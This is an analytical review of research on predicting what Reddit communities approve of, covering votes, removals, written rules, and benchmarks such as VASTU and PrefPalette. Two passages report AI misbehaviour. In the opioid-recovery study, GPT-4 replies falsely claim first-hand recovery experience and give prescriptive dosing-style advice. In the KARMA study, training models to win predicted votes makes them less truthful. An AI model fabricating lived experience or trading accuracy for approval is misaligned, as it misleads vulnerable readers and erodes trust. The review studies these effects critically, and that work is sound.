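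The formality scores come from comparing comments in pairs. GPT-4 labelled which comment in each pair was more formal, and the researchers trained a smaller model to make the same judgement. A comment's score is the share of other comments that the smaller model rates as less formal, so a score of 0.2 for "ty!" means that it rates a fifth of them as less formal than "ty!".

Each subreddit has its own vote predictor, which takes the comment, the post's title and the time as input. Given two real comments, the predictors picked the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time (±4.1), compared with 50% for guessing. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comments, but errors that always go in the same direction don't.

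A bigger worry is that nobody voted on the rewritten comments. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, wrote five versions of each original, ranging, for example, from very casual to very formal, and filters discarded a third of them. Annotators who knew the subreddits judged 71% of the remaining rewrites suitable for posting, compared with 91% of the originals. So a more formal rewrite may also be a bit odd, and its predicted votes may reflect the oddness.

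### Return potential curves

Park and colleagues use these predictions to draw return potential curves, an idea from the social psychologist Jay Jackson in 1966. The horizontal axis shows how much of some behaviour a person displays, and the vertical axis shows how much the group approves. Here is an invented example for two forums, with average predicted votes at five levels of formality:

| | Very casual | Casual | Neutral | Formal | Very formal |
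|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science forum | −2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Parody forum | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The curve peaks at the "point of maximum return", which is "formal" for the science forum and "casual" for the parody. A curve is more informative than a single correlation between formality and votes because people often prefer a moderate amount. On the science forum, formality helps up to a point and then starts to sound pompous.

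The 13 real communities cover gender, politics, science and finance, and the researchers examined politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. In the politics subreddits, neutral comments did about as well as formal ones, but predicted votes fell steeply as comments became more casual. Someone who saw only the overall trend might wrongly advise a neutral writer to be more formal.

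On r/askscience, serious and supportive comments did best. Its parody, r/shittyaskscience, had a weaker preference for supportive comments. People familiar with both communities would expect roughly this result, which is reassuring for a new method.

Rewriting is useful here because real comments on r/askscience are mostly serious and those on the parody mostly sarcastic, which leaves few similar comments to compare. The vote predictor has a similar problem. It was trained on r/askscience's own comments, which include few jokes because the subreddit bans them and Park and colleagues left out deleted comments. The remaining jokes are those that moderators spared or missed, so they may be a poor guide to how members would vote on an ordinary joke.

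Like Koshy and colleagues, Park and colleagues found that people adapt to the community they are in. People who post in r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profane jargon and reckless trades, write more formally and supportively and joke less when they post in r/stocks.

### Are votes a fair measure of approval?

A comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as what they thought of it. Suppose someone posts a joke two minutes after a thread opens, and 2,000 people read it. A careful answer arrives two hours later, when only 200 people are still reading. If 3% of readers upvote the joke and 15% upvote the answer, the joke gets 60 votes and the answer gets 30, even though readers were five times as likely to upvote the answer.

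Ranking by score widens this gap, because comments near the top get more readers and so more votes. Glenski and Weninger (2016) note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, while popular posts often received thousands. A comment may therefore have a low score only because it arrived late.

The votes people can see may also influence how they vote. This is hard to detect from observation alone, since a comment with many early votes may get more later because it's good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, therefore ran a randomised experiment on a social news site. They gave some comments one fake upvote and others one fake downvote, then compared those comments' later ratings with the ratings of comments they hadn't altered.

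The fake upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The fake downvote had no such lasting effect because users corrected it. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review by one of the researchers, explains that the fake downvote made people more likely to vote the comment down, but even more likely to vote it up.

The average score on the site was 1.9, so a 25% increase is only about half a point. The effect matters more for the most popular comments. A fake upvote made a comment 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, according to the same article. Suppose that 5% of comments normally earn the label "high", and that one lucky early upvote raises this to 6.5%. Then 23% of the lucky comments labeled "high" (1.5 out of every 6.5) wouldn't have earned the label without the extra vote. A model trained on these labels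 would be fitted partly to luck rather than merit.

An early vote could affect later votes by attracting more voters or by changing what they think. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the team followed the same users over time and concluded that changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect. A platform could correct for the extra voters by dividing votes by views, but this wouldn't remove the effect of changed opinions.

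Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Their program randomly gave an upvote, a downvote or nothing to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and checked the scores four days later. The results were different:

| | Effect of a fake upvote | Effect of a fake downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in Muchnik and colleagues | +25% | No lasting change |
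| Reddit posts in Glenski and Weninger | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments in Glenski and Weninger | No clear gain | −37% |

One possible explanation is that the earlier site didn't rank comments by score. On Reddit, a downvote can push a comment down to where few people will see it and offset the downvote. But the result for Reddit comments may not be reliable. Each comment supposedly had an equal chance of an upvote, a downvote or neither, yet the groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce groups that uneven, so something else affected which group comments ended up in, and it may have affected their scores too.

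The timing of the random vote mattered less than the researchers expected. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* quotes their finding that a delay of up to an hour generally made no significant difference to a post's final score.

*Culling the herd* (2016), drawing on experiments with video on demand, tentatively suggests that herding may also be weaker when people have outside information about quality. If that's right, votes on Reddit could be least reliable where accuracy matters most. Readers know at once whether a joke amuses them, but most can't tell whether an answer about black holes is correct, so they may well trust its score.

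Most Reddit users don't vote, so a score reflects the tastes of an active minority. Some voters aren't members of the subreddit, and the score doesn't distinguish their votes from those of regulars. A popular thread can attract strangers, and some politics subreddits have rules against "brigading", in which outsiders arrive together to sway a vote.

### Why researchers still use votes

Despite these problems, votes are hard to replace. Park and colleagues collected 49.3 million comments from r/wallstreetbets alone, more than any survey could. People also vote as they use a forum, without a researcher asking them to describe it. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, note that surveys may capture people's aspirations rather than their behavior. For example, someone may want more thoughtful discussion but still upvote memes.

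Researchers can also correct for some of the distortions. The vote predictor in VALUESCOPE accounts for when a comment was posted, and Goyal and colleagues compare posts from the same subreddit and day by authors with similar track records. Lucky early votes should mostly cancel out in a large dataset, since they help good and bad comments alike.

Training a model on more comments doesn't remove a systematic advantage that some comments have in votes. For example, jokes take less time to write than careful answers, so they may tend to arrive earlier. If so, they will get extra votes for being early, and the votes will exaggerate the community's taste for jokes.

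In 2013 Reddit began letting moderators hide comment scores for a set time to limit bandwagon voting. This can help a little, but it doesn't hide a comment's position on the page.

### What removals add

Moderators' removals show more directly what a community's leaders won't accept. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) identifies the phrases that predicted removal in each of 97 subreddits, reanalyzing removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected in 2016 and 2017.

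For each subreddit, the researchers trained a model that splits a comment into two pieces, scores each piece, and combines the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because the models can score pieces, the researchers could then score a phrase by itself with each model and compare the results across subreddits.

In r/fantasyfootball, "thinking about starting" and "should I use" strongly predicted removal. These phrases are harmless almost everywhere else, but people use them to ask for advice about their own teams, and the forum bans separate threads about those. In r/Games, the names of some games and companies predicted removal, apparently because moderators often deleted complaints about the companies. A newcomer might not guess this from rules such as "be civil" and "no low-quality comments".

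Kim and colleagues also tested whether the written rules would have been enough. The table compares versions of BERT, a small language model they trained on removals, with ChatGPT, which they only prompted.

| Model | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the subreddit's own removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained on removals from 60 subreddits | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
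| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

ChatGPT did no better with the rules than with just the subreddit's name, but the comparison puts the rules at a slight disadvantage. The researchers asked whether moderators would delete the comment when they gave ChatGPT the name, but whether the rules prohibited it when they gave ChatGPT the rules. The answers can differ if moderators delete things that the rules don't mention. The researchers also seem to have used the subreddits' current rules to predict removals from years earlier.

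The rules helped in some subreddits with unusual standards, raising ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games. BERT, trained on each subreddit's removals, still did much better (0.82 and 0.85).

A model trained on past removals can also learn to flag harmless comments. Kim and colleagues had language models write 50 harmless comments containing the word "mod", short for moderator. Of the 60 subreddit models they tested, 16 flagged all 50. These models had presumably learned to associate mentions of moderators with complaints about them.

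In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained "mod". These rates are inflated because about half of the comments in the dataset are removed ones, compared with about 5% on Reddit itself. To correct for this, each surviving comment has to count 19 times. Nine removed comments for every surviving one then becomes nine for every 19, so the real removal rate would be about 32%. That's still very high, but a filter that deleted every comment containing "mod" would be wrong about two times in three.

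### What written rules leave out

Rules are the easiest record of a community's norms to read, and they mostly list what to avoid. Goyal and colleagues asked whether people can also learn from the rules how to write posts that the community likes. They first used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, made from May to September 2020, to estimate which features of language help a post reach the top quarter of scores in its subreddit.

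The table shows some of their odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. The last column shows how this would affect a post that otherwise had a 50% chance.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for narrow help | 1.43 | 59% |
| Is easier to read | 1.40 | 58% |
| Uses more numbers | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| Hedges more ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 49% |
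| Is more toxic | 0.95 | 49% |
| Contains a higher share of questions | 0.71 | 42% |

Goyal and colleagues call these effects causal, assuming they have controlled for everything that affects both how people write and how many votes they get. That's a strong assumption, especially since they analysed only text and many popular posts contain pictures.

The researchers then read the rules of five subreddits, including r/worldnews and r/DnD, and looked for ten features that their results had linked to votes. The rules often covered clear titles and hostility, but they almost never suggested using numbers, making comparisons or explaining causes. The researchers call this a "policy-practice gap".

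The gap is real but not very surprising. Using more numbers raises a 50% chance to only 50.5%, which is too small an effect to justify a rule. Moderators write most rules to tell people what will get their posts removed, so the rules can be accurate without including writing advice. Five subreddits are also too few to generalise from, particularly as the researchers chose the ones where their models worked best.

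The penalty for questions matters more. Someone whose graphics card has just died may get few votes because few others have the same problem. That doesn't necessarily mean the community disapproves of the question, and helping with such problems may be one of its main purposes. A writing assistant trained on votes would advise this person to start a discussion about graphics cards in general. Goyal and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that such tools first ask people whether they want visibility, answers or discussion.

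Training on a community's own votes also helps more in some communities than in others. Models trained on single subreddits had an average AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.654 for one model trained on all 100. The single-subreddit models had the largest advantage in communities with distinctive language, such as r/nosleep, where people post horror stories. The pooled model did better in several meme communities, probably because the text there contains little of what people are voting on.

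Rules can change behaviour as well as describe it. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in r/science in which posting the rules at the top of discussions raised compliance among first-time commenters by about eight percentage points. A new rule may therefore fit a community's later norms better than it fits votes cast before the rule existed.

### Combining the records

In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of evidence to list the norms for giving support in five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. The stakes are higher than in a gaming forum because a popular but bad suggestion about a dose could hurt someone.

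The researchers started with 42 written rules, set aside those that weren't about text replies, and grouped the rest into six norms, such as respecting anonymity and not telling people what dose to take. They then chose 50 posts whose replies had received very different scores. Two coders compared the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each post and wrote down why members might have preferred one to the other. Finally, the researchers added norms from 61 earlier papers.

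The votes and papers added a lot to the final list, including norms about citing sources, sharing personal experience and not overwhelming someone in distress, none of which are in the written rules. The votes alone are weak evidence, though, because they cover only 100 replies and the coders had to guess the voters' reasons.

The sources can also conflict. Members use words such as "clean" and "addicts" among themselves, and the researchers treat speaking in the community's own vocabulary as a norm. But the written rules forbid stigmatising language, and the US National Institute on Drug Abuse considers both words stigmatising. A recovering user can jokingly call himself an addict, but the word sounds quite different coming from a chatbot.

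Mittal and colleagues then had GPT-4, a 2023 model, reply to posts from these subreddits, and used another language model to judge whether the replies followed the norms. Between 94% and 99% respected anonymity, avoided encouraging people to trade drugs or money, and didn't advertise anything. Only 5% cited a source.

The researchers suggest that communities should write down more of their unwritten norms, partly because GPT-4 followed some written norms, such as the one on advertising, so well. But it may have done well on advertising simply because it had nothing to sell, and it did worse on other written norms. About 35% of replies broke the norm against prescriptive advice, and about 40% failed to give the kind of support the person needed, which the rules also cover.

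The most troubling replies appeared to follow the community's norm of valuing advice from people who have been through recovery. Of GPT-4's replies, 30% offered "lived experience", and one included a claim to have "been through the process of quitting subs" (Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction). Members upvote such stories because they believe them. A model that learns from votes can copy the first-person style without the experience that made the stories worth reading, and a score based on votes might well reward the imitation.

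### Which record should a platform use?

It depends on what the platform is trying to do.

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | What active readers like, including things nobody has written down | Comments few people saw, members who don't vote, useful posts with a small audience |
| Removals | Where moderators draw the line in practice | What makes a comment good, the reasons for a removal, violations nobody noticed |
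| Written rules | What moderators are prepared to state publicly, from a forum's first day | Unwritten habits, local taste, how strictly moderators enforce each rule |

A tool that flags comments for moderators should learn mainly from removals. Its developers should also check it against the written rules and some harmless test comments, so that it doesn't flag every mention of a moderator. A tool that highlights good comments needs votes, ideally adjusted for when each comment appeared and how many people saw it. It should also exclude anything moderators would remove. A new forum has neither votes nor removals, so its tools have to start with the rules. None of these records shows how members would like the forum to change, which is one reason to survey members as well.

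When members upvote a comment and moderators then remove it, the two groups may disagree about what the forum is for. It would be better for a developer to show a sample of these comments to both groups than to drop them from the training data because their labels conflict.

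## Which approach better predicts what a community will approve?

Models that learn from votes have so far predicted approval better than models based on Schwartz's values. The size of the gap is less clear, because the main comparison put the value-based models at a disadvantage.

One comparison of the two approaches uses VASTU, a benchmark of Reddit comments by Goyal and colleagues. It covers 15 subreddits, three each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half of the comments are in their subreddit's top 5% by score, and the other half are below the 70th percentile.

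The researchers prompted language models in four ways. In the simplest, they asked whether a comment would be in its subreddit's top 5%. In the second, they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in the third, they added three labelled comments from the same subreddit. In the fourth, they listed Schwartz's ten original values and asked which ones the comment expressed, which ones the community probably cared about, and whether the two sets matched.

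| System | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the least toxic comments highest | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| DialogRPT, trained in 2020 on votes from across Reddit | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, simplest prompt | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, with three labelled comments | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, with Schwartz's values | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 0.65 | 0.61 |
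| Logistic regression, local | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| ModernBERT, pooled | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| ModernBERT, local | 0.74 | 0.72 |

ModernBERT is a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. The researchers also gave it measurements of each comment, such as its politeness and readability.

### Did Schwartz's values help?

Adding Schwartz's values raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.41 to 0.48, but its AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.60. When a model answers yes or no on a balanced test set, AUROC is the share of comments it gets right, so GPT-4o got 60 comments in 100 right instead of 58.

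F1 rose more because GPT-4o predicted approval more often. The two scores together imply that the simplest prompt found about 29% of the approved comments and wrongly picked 13% of the others. With Schwartz's values, these figures rose to about 37% and 17%. F1 is a poor guide here because a program that predicted approval for every comment would score 0.67, higher than any of the prompted models.

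Even the small gain in AUROC may not be real. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.58 in the paper's main results but 0.60 in a later check, a difference as large as the gain from the values. The results also varied between models. Schwartz's values lowered GPT-4o-mini's AUROC by 0.01 and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.04.

Three labelled comments from the subreddit raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.02, the same amount as the values did. This is the closest VASTU comes to directly comparing universal values with local evidence, because the model stays the same, but three comments is very little local evidence.

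The prompt also gave the values little chance to help. It told the model to write its prediction first and the values afterwards. GPT-4o produces text in order, so it had committed to an answer before it wrote anything about values. GPT-5-mini can reason before it answers, which may be why it gained the most. The step-by-step prompt had the same flaw, so its poor results with GPT-4o are weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help. (GPT-5-mini is better evidence, since it does reason and had the lowest scores of all.)

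Goyal and colleagues describe the prompted models as too conservative, with false-negative rates above 80% without special help. GPT-5-mini's scores imply a rate of about 88%, though GPT-4o's imply only about 71%. But the prompts referred to the top 5% and didn't include the fact that half of the test comments were in it. A model that applied the 5% figure literally would pick about one comment in 20 and miss most of the approved ones.

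### Approval data or separate models?

The local ModernBERT models, each trained on one subreddit, beat the Schwartz prompt by 0.14. A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 subreddits together beats it by 0.13, so training separate models adds only 0.01. The result therefore favours learning from approval data far more clearly than training a separate model for each community.

A pooled model can learn different standards for different forums because a comment's wording often reveals its forum, so the model's results don't show that communities all like the same things. Someone who mentions a pension, for example, is probably not in a gaming subreddit. ModernBERT can learn to treat a joke differently depending on the surrounding words, apparently without being told which subreddit it came from. Logistic regression gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can't adapt as easily, and it gained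 0.04 from local training.

The pooled model also had 15 times as much training data as each local model. The local models still came out ahead by 0.01, which suggests that a comment from the target community is more useful for training than one from elsewhere. But the difference is tiny, and the researchers didn't test whether it could be due to chance.

Local training mattered more in two of the studies of posts and removals described earlier. It added 0.07 in the study by Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, which pooled 100 subreddits, and 0.10 in the study by Kim and colleagues, which pooled 60. One model may work better for 15 communities than for that many, and removals may depend more on local rules than votes do. On a platform with many unusual forums, pooling may therefore lower performance by more than 0.01.

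One compromise is to train a single model on all the data and then adjust it with each community's votes. Goyal and colleagues suggest doing this with small add-on models but didn't test them.

### Yes-or-no answers

The 0.13 gap between the Schwartz prompt and pooled training probably exaggerates the benefit of approval data, because GPT-4o could only answer "high" or "low" while ModernBERT gave probabilities.

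As a rough calculation, suppose that ModernBERT's scores for approved and unapproved comments follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If it could only output yes or no, using the best possible cut-off, its AUROC would fall from 0.73 to about 0.67, and its lead over GPT-4o would shrink from 0.13 to 0.07. Some of the remaining gap may be due to GPT-4o's poor cut-off, which the question about the top 5% encouraged.

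Gemma may have had the same advantage as ModernBERT. On a balanced test set, a model that gives only yes-or-no answers and has an F1 of 0.42 can't have an AUROC above 0.63, even if it has no false positives. Gemma's AUROC is 0.65, so the researchers probably calculated it from probabilities. If so, their finding that small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4o is also uncertain.

*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different ranking task. GPT-5.4 ranked candidates slightly less well than the older GPT-4.1-mini by one measure, mainly because the researchers could read graded probabilities only from GPT-4.1-mini.

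### What GPT-4o got wrong

Goyal and colleagues reviewed 150 mistakes, ten from each subreddit, and sorted them into six types using the reasons GPT-4o gave for its answers. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong community norm | Dismisses "Bank your shit, Kevin" on the gaming forum as irrelevant | Misses an approved comment |
| Assuming more effort is better | Rejects "Call a lawyer. Today." on a legal forum as too short | Misses an approved comment |
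| Missing thread context | Finds "The second one, easily" unclear because it can't see the question | Misses an approved comment |
| Wrong standard of evidence | Accepts a confident but mistaken answer about Rome on r/AskHistorians | Either kind of error |
| Misreading humour or sarcasm | Takes "Great, another update, what could go wrong" as sincere | Either kind of error |
| Penalising profanity | Marks down "Holy shit, congratulations!" | Misses an approved comment |

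Some of these errors were almost inevitable, because the researchers took them from the version of the test in which GPT-4o saw only the comment. Nobody could reliably judge a comment like "The second one, easily" on its own. The list also doesn't show how common each error was, and the model's stated reasons may not be what caused its answers.

A fairer test is to show the models the subreddit's description and the comment being answered. AUROC improved for all five language models:

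| Model | Comment only | With subreddit description | With description and parent comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The fine-tuned models improved most when given the parent comment, which added 0.05 to each. GPT-4o improved more when told which subreddit it was judging. The researchers didn't try ModernBERT with parent comments, so it may be fairly easy to build a better system than any in the benchmark.

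Some forums were also harder to predict than others. ModernBERT's local models averaged 0.76 in the politics subreddits but 0.72 in gaming and science.

### Does the same language work everywhere?

Goyal and colleagues also looked at which features raised or lowered predictions in each kind of forum. They applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that produced it, to XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees.

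| Feature of the comment | Pushed towards approval | Pushed away from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial language (politeness, support, agreement) | Advice (+0.121) | Gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048), politics (−0.029) |
| Talking about oneself ("I", "me") | Advice (+0.098) | Science (−0.070), questions and answers (−0.066) |
| Asking questions | Questions and answers (+0.049), science (+0.036) | Advice (−0.067), politics (−0.035) |

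These patterns make sense because someone who has just lost their job may welcome sympathy and a story from a person who has been through it, while a reader of r/science may care more about the study than about commenters' anecdotes.

The averages are hard to interpret because they depend on how common a feature is as well as on how the model weights it. A single model that gave kind language the same positive weight everywhere could still produce a plus for advice forums and a minus for gaming forums in the table, because kind language is more common than average in advice forums and less common in gaming forums. The paper doesn't specify whether this analysis used pooled or local models.

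Still, the difference between forums is probably real. In the researchers' earlier study of 80 subreddits, prosocial comments also did better than other comments in some communities and worse in many more.

### How far do these results carry?

All the comments in VASTU date from May 2016 to February 2017. Slang, politics and the subreddits' members have changed since then. The researchers ran each language model only once, and none of the models they tested is among the leading ones of late 2026. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were poor at this task with these prompts, but it doesn't show that prompting can't work.

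The choice of the top 5% matters less. Using the top 10% or the top 1% instead lowered or raised the scores, but the four systems the researchers checked stayed in the same order.

The best systems are also less useful than their scores suggest. In an ordinary thread, only one comment in 20 is in the top 5%, not one in two. Suppose a tool finds 70% of those comments and wrongly flags 35% of the rest. Among 1,000 comments, it would find 35 of the 50 best and flag about 332 others, so fewer than one in ten of its picks would be right. A tool could highlight only the comments it scored highest, but it would then miss most of the best ones.

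### Universal attributes with local weights

A platform can combine a universal list with local votes by measuring the same attributes everywhere and learning from each community's votes how much each attribute matters. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, tested this on 45 subreddits, using Schwartz's ten original values and nine norms of style: formality, length, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy.

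To measure each attribute, the researchers first had a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite real comments at five levels, for example from unsupportive to very supportive, with the aim of keeping everything else the same. They then trained a small model for each attribute to identify which of two versions had more of it. These models were right at least 98% of the time on new rewrites. That is a fairly easy test, because the rewrites exaggerate differences in the attribute. It doesn't show that the models can detect tradition or benevolence in ordinary comments, where human readers often disagree about them.

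The next step was to predict which of two comments on a post got more votes. PrefPalette's main model reads the post and the comment and turns them into a long list of numbers, *h*. Each attribute model produces a list of its own, and the system combines them:

*combined = h + γ(α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₁₉h₁₉)*

The α's are the weights on the nineteen attributes. They add up to 1, and the model chooses them afresh for each post and comment. The number γ controls how much the attributes count compared with the text. The system turns the combined list into a single score *s* for each comment and calculates:

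*probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))*

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. During training, the system adjusts its weights so that the comment with more votes tends to get the higher score. It also gradually stops using the attribute models, so the finished system can work without them.

The feed by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranks posts only by their value scores. PrefPalette also reads the text, so it can learn who Kevin is, but this leaves less for Schwartz's values to contribute.

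| Subreddit | No attributes | Schwartz's ten values | Nine style norms | All nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/destiny2 | 71.2% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 72.9% |
| r/humor | 87.3% | 88.6% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| r/unpopularopinion | 69.0% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| r/KitchenConfidential | 77.4% | 78.3% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| r/Conservative | 74.5% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| r/TooAfraidToAsk | 70.8% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
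| Average of all 45 | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.9% |

Adding Schwartz's values to a model that had already learned from votes raised its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Adding the style norms raised it by 0.8 points, and adding both raised it by 1.2. The model made about 4% fewer mistakes with the values and 7% fewer with both.

The content of the values may not have produced even this gain. Adding them also meant adding ten models trained on a large collection of rewritten comments, which might help regardless of which attributes were used. The researchers could check by adding ten attributes that should be unrelated to approval.

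In r/humor, the style norms helped much more than the values (4.5 points against 1.3). This is unsurprising, since humour is one of the nine style norms but has no close match among Schwartz's values. In r/destiny2 and r/KitchenConfidential, the values helped slightly more, but the difference was too small to mean much.

PrefPalette's weights might still be useful for describing communities. It gave the most weight to length and stimulation in r/AskHistorians, and to directness and sarcasm in r/RoastMe, where people ask strangers to insult them. Other weights are stranger, such as the one for tradition in r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for gloomy jokes. A large weight shows only that the model relied on an attribute, which the community may like or dislike.

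Li and colleagues checked a few of the model's weights against human ratings from r/AskHistorians. Stimulation, which had a large weight, had a correlation of 0.10 with approval, and power, which had a small weight, had a correlation of −0.06. The researchers say this confirms the weights, but with only 100 comment pairs per attribute, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

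Some separate evidence suggests that Schwartz's values matter in online discussion. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) links persuasion to how well people's expressed values match. This is only an association, and people who express similar values may already have been closer to agreeing.

### Accuracy on later comments

PrefPalette's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 69.3% when the researchers trained it on comments from 2022 and tested it on comments from January 2023. Guessing gives 50%, so the system lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Li and colleagues call this strong performance because the other systems did worse:

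| System | Comments from 2022 | Comments from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| Text and posting time | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.9% | Not tested |

The size of the drop is surprising because communities probably don't change their tastes that much in a month. The models may have learned things tied to 2022, such as running jokes and news stories, or a quirk in how the data was collected.

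The first row is the most worrying. A model trained on votes beat GPT-4o by 23 points on comments from the same year, but on later comments it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o had on the 2022 comments. Adding posting time brought the later score back up to 68.0%. Comments posted early tend to get more votes, so much of the better systems' remaining accuracy in January may have come from predicting which comments get seen rather than what the community likes.

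VASTU could have the same problem. Its training and test comments come from the same nine months, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their models could predict later approval. A platform always has to judge new comments, so it should keep retraining its models and test them on comments written after the training data ends.

PrefPalette answers one objection to VASTU, that the cut-off may have been set wrong. It asked GPT-4o to choose between two comments, which requires no cut-off, and the trained systems still did much better than GPT-4o on comments from 2022.

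The two sets of figures can't otherwise be compared directly, even though AUROC and accuracy on pairs both measure how often a model puts the better comment first. VASTU compares very popular comments with ordinary ones from anywhere in the subreddit, while PrefPalette compares two comments on the same post, which may differ by a single vote. PrefPalette also uses the post and the posting time, and the two differ in their communities, years and amounts of training data. PrefPalette's 91.6% accuracy in r/AskHistorians therefore doesn't show that it is better than VASTU's local ModernBERT models, which had an average AUROC of 0.75 for the three question-and-answer subreddits, including r/AskHistorians.

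### Newer tests

The best newer evidence comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which examines how much of people's preferences a model can predict from criteria that someone has put into words. Its 42 tasks include predicting votes on r/Jokes and on r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories in response to a prompt.

For each task, the researchers had several programs search the data for criteria that predict success, such as whether a story reads well aloud. A language model scored each text on these criteria, and a second model learned from people's past choices how to combine the scores. They compared this with a model that learned from the same choices but could also read the text. Both approaches gave graded scores, so neither had GPT-4o's disadvantage in VASTU.

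On r/WritingPrompts, 144 named criteria predicted community approval with an AUROC of 0.665, and the researchers estimate that finding more criteria would raise it only to 0.668. A model given the stories themselves reached 0.79. Some of its advantage came from misleading clues, but the researchers estimate that it would still score about 0.73 without those clues. The criteria did much better on r/Jokes, where they captured about 85% of what was predictable.

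This result counts against Schwartz's list in a way that VASTU's result does not. These criteria came from each task's own data and still missed a lot, so a list written in advance for all of human life will probably miss more. Spangher and colleagues also tried separate sets of weights for different kinds of text, which made almost no difference on r/WritingPrompts. At least for stories, then, a list seems to fall short because it leaves things out, rather than because everyone has to share it.

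Newer prompted models have not clearly solved the problem either. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models a profile of a community and about four comments, and asked which comment the community would prefer. The data covers 6,919 communities from December 2020 to September 2025. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, 37% for Grok-4 and about 25% for guessing. The models did worse in small communities, where a platform would also have the fewest votes to learn from. They did better when they saw the community's actual conversations instead of a summary, so models can make some use of local evidence in a prompt.

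*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 207 subreddits. The models had to write a comment reacting to a news story about Covid, and the researchers compared its attitude and tone with those of the most upvoted real comments. Telling the models which subreddit they were writing for made their overall picture of each community more accurate, but it barely helped them predict reactions to a particular story. The share of comments with a matching attitude rose from 59% to 63% for Gemini 3.1 and fell from 63% to 62% for Gemini 2.5. This is only indirect evidence about approval, because the models wrote typical comments rather than judging real ones.

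In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), small fine-tuned models also outperformed prompted ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, at classifying Reddit users' responses to misinformation. That task has little to do with approval, but the result suggests that the advantage of training isn't limited to comparisons with GPT-4o.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) provide further support for pooled training. They trained one small model on 400,000 comments from about 14,000 communities to predict whether a reply would get at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. They gave it the conversation but not the subreddit's name, and it reached an AUROC of 0.75. Adding details such as the subreddit and the time improved its predictions.

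They then used both versions to train other language models, rewarding replies that the predictor scored highly. One version predicted votes less accurately because it had seen only the conversation, but training with it produced better results on tests of humour and sentiment. In every version of the experiment, however, training for predicted votes made the models less truthful. Developers who use a predictor of approval to score a chatbot's answers would need to check separately whether those answers are true.

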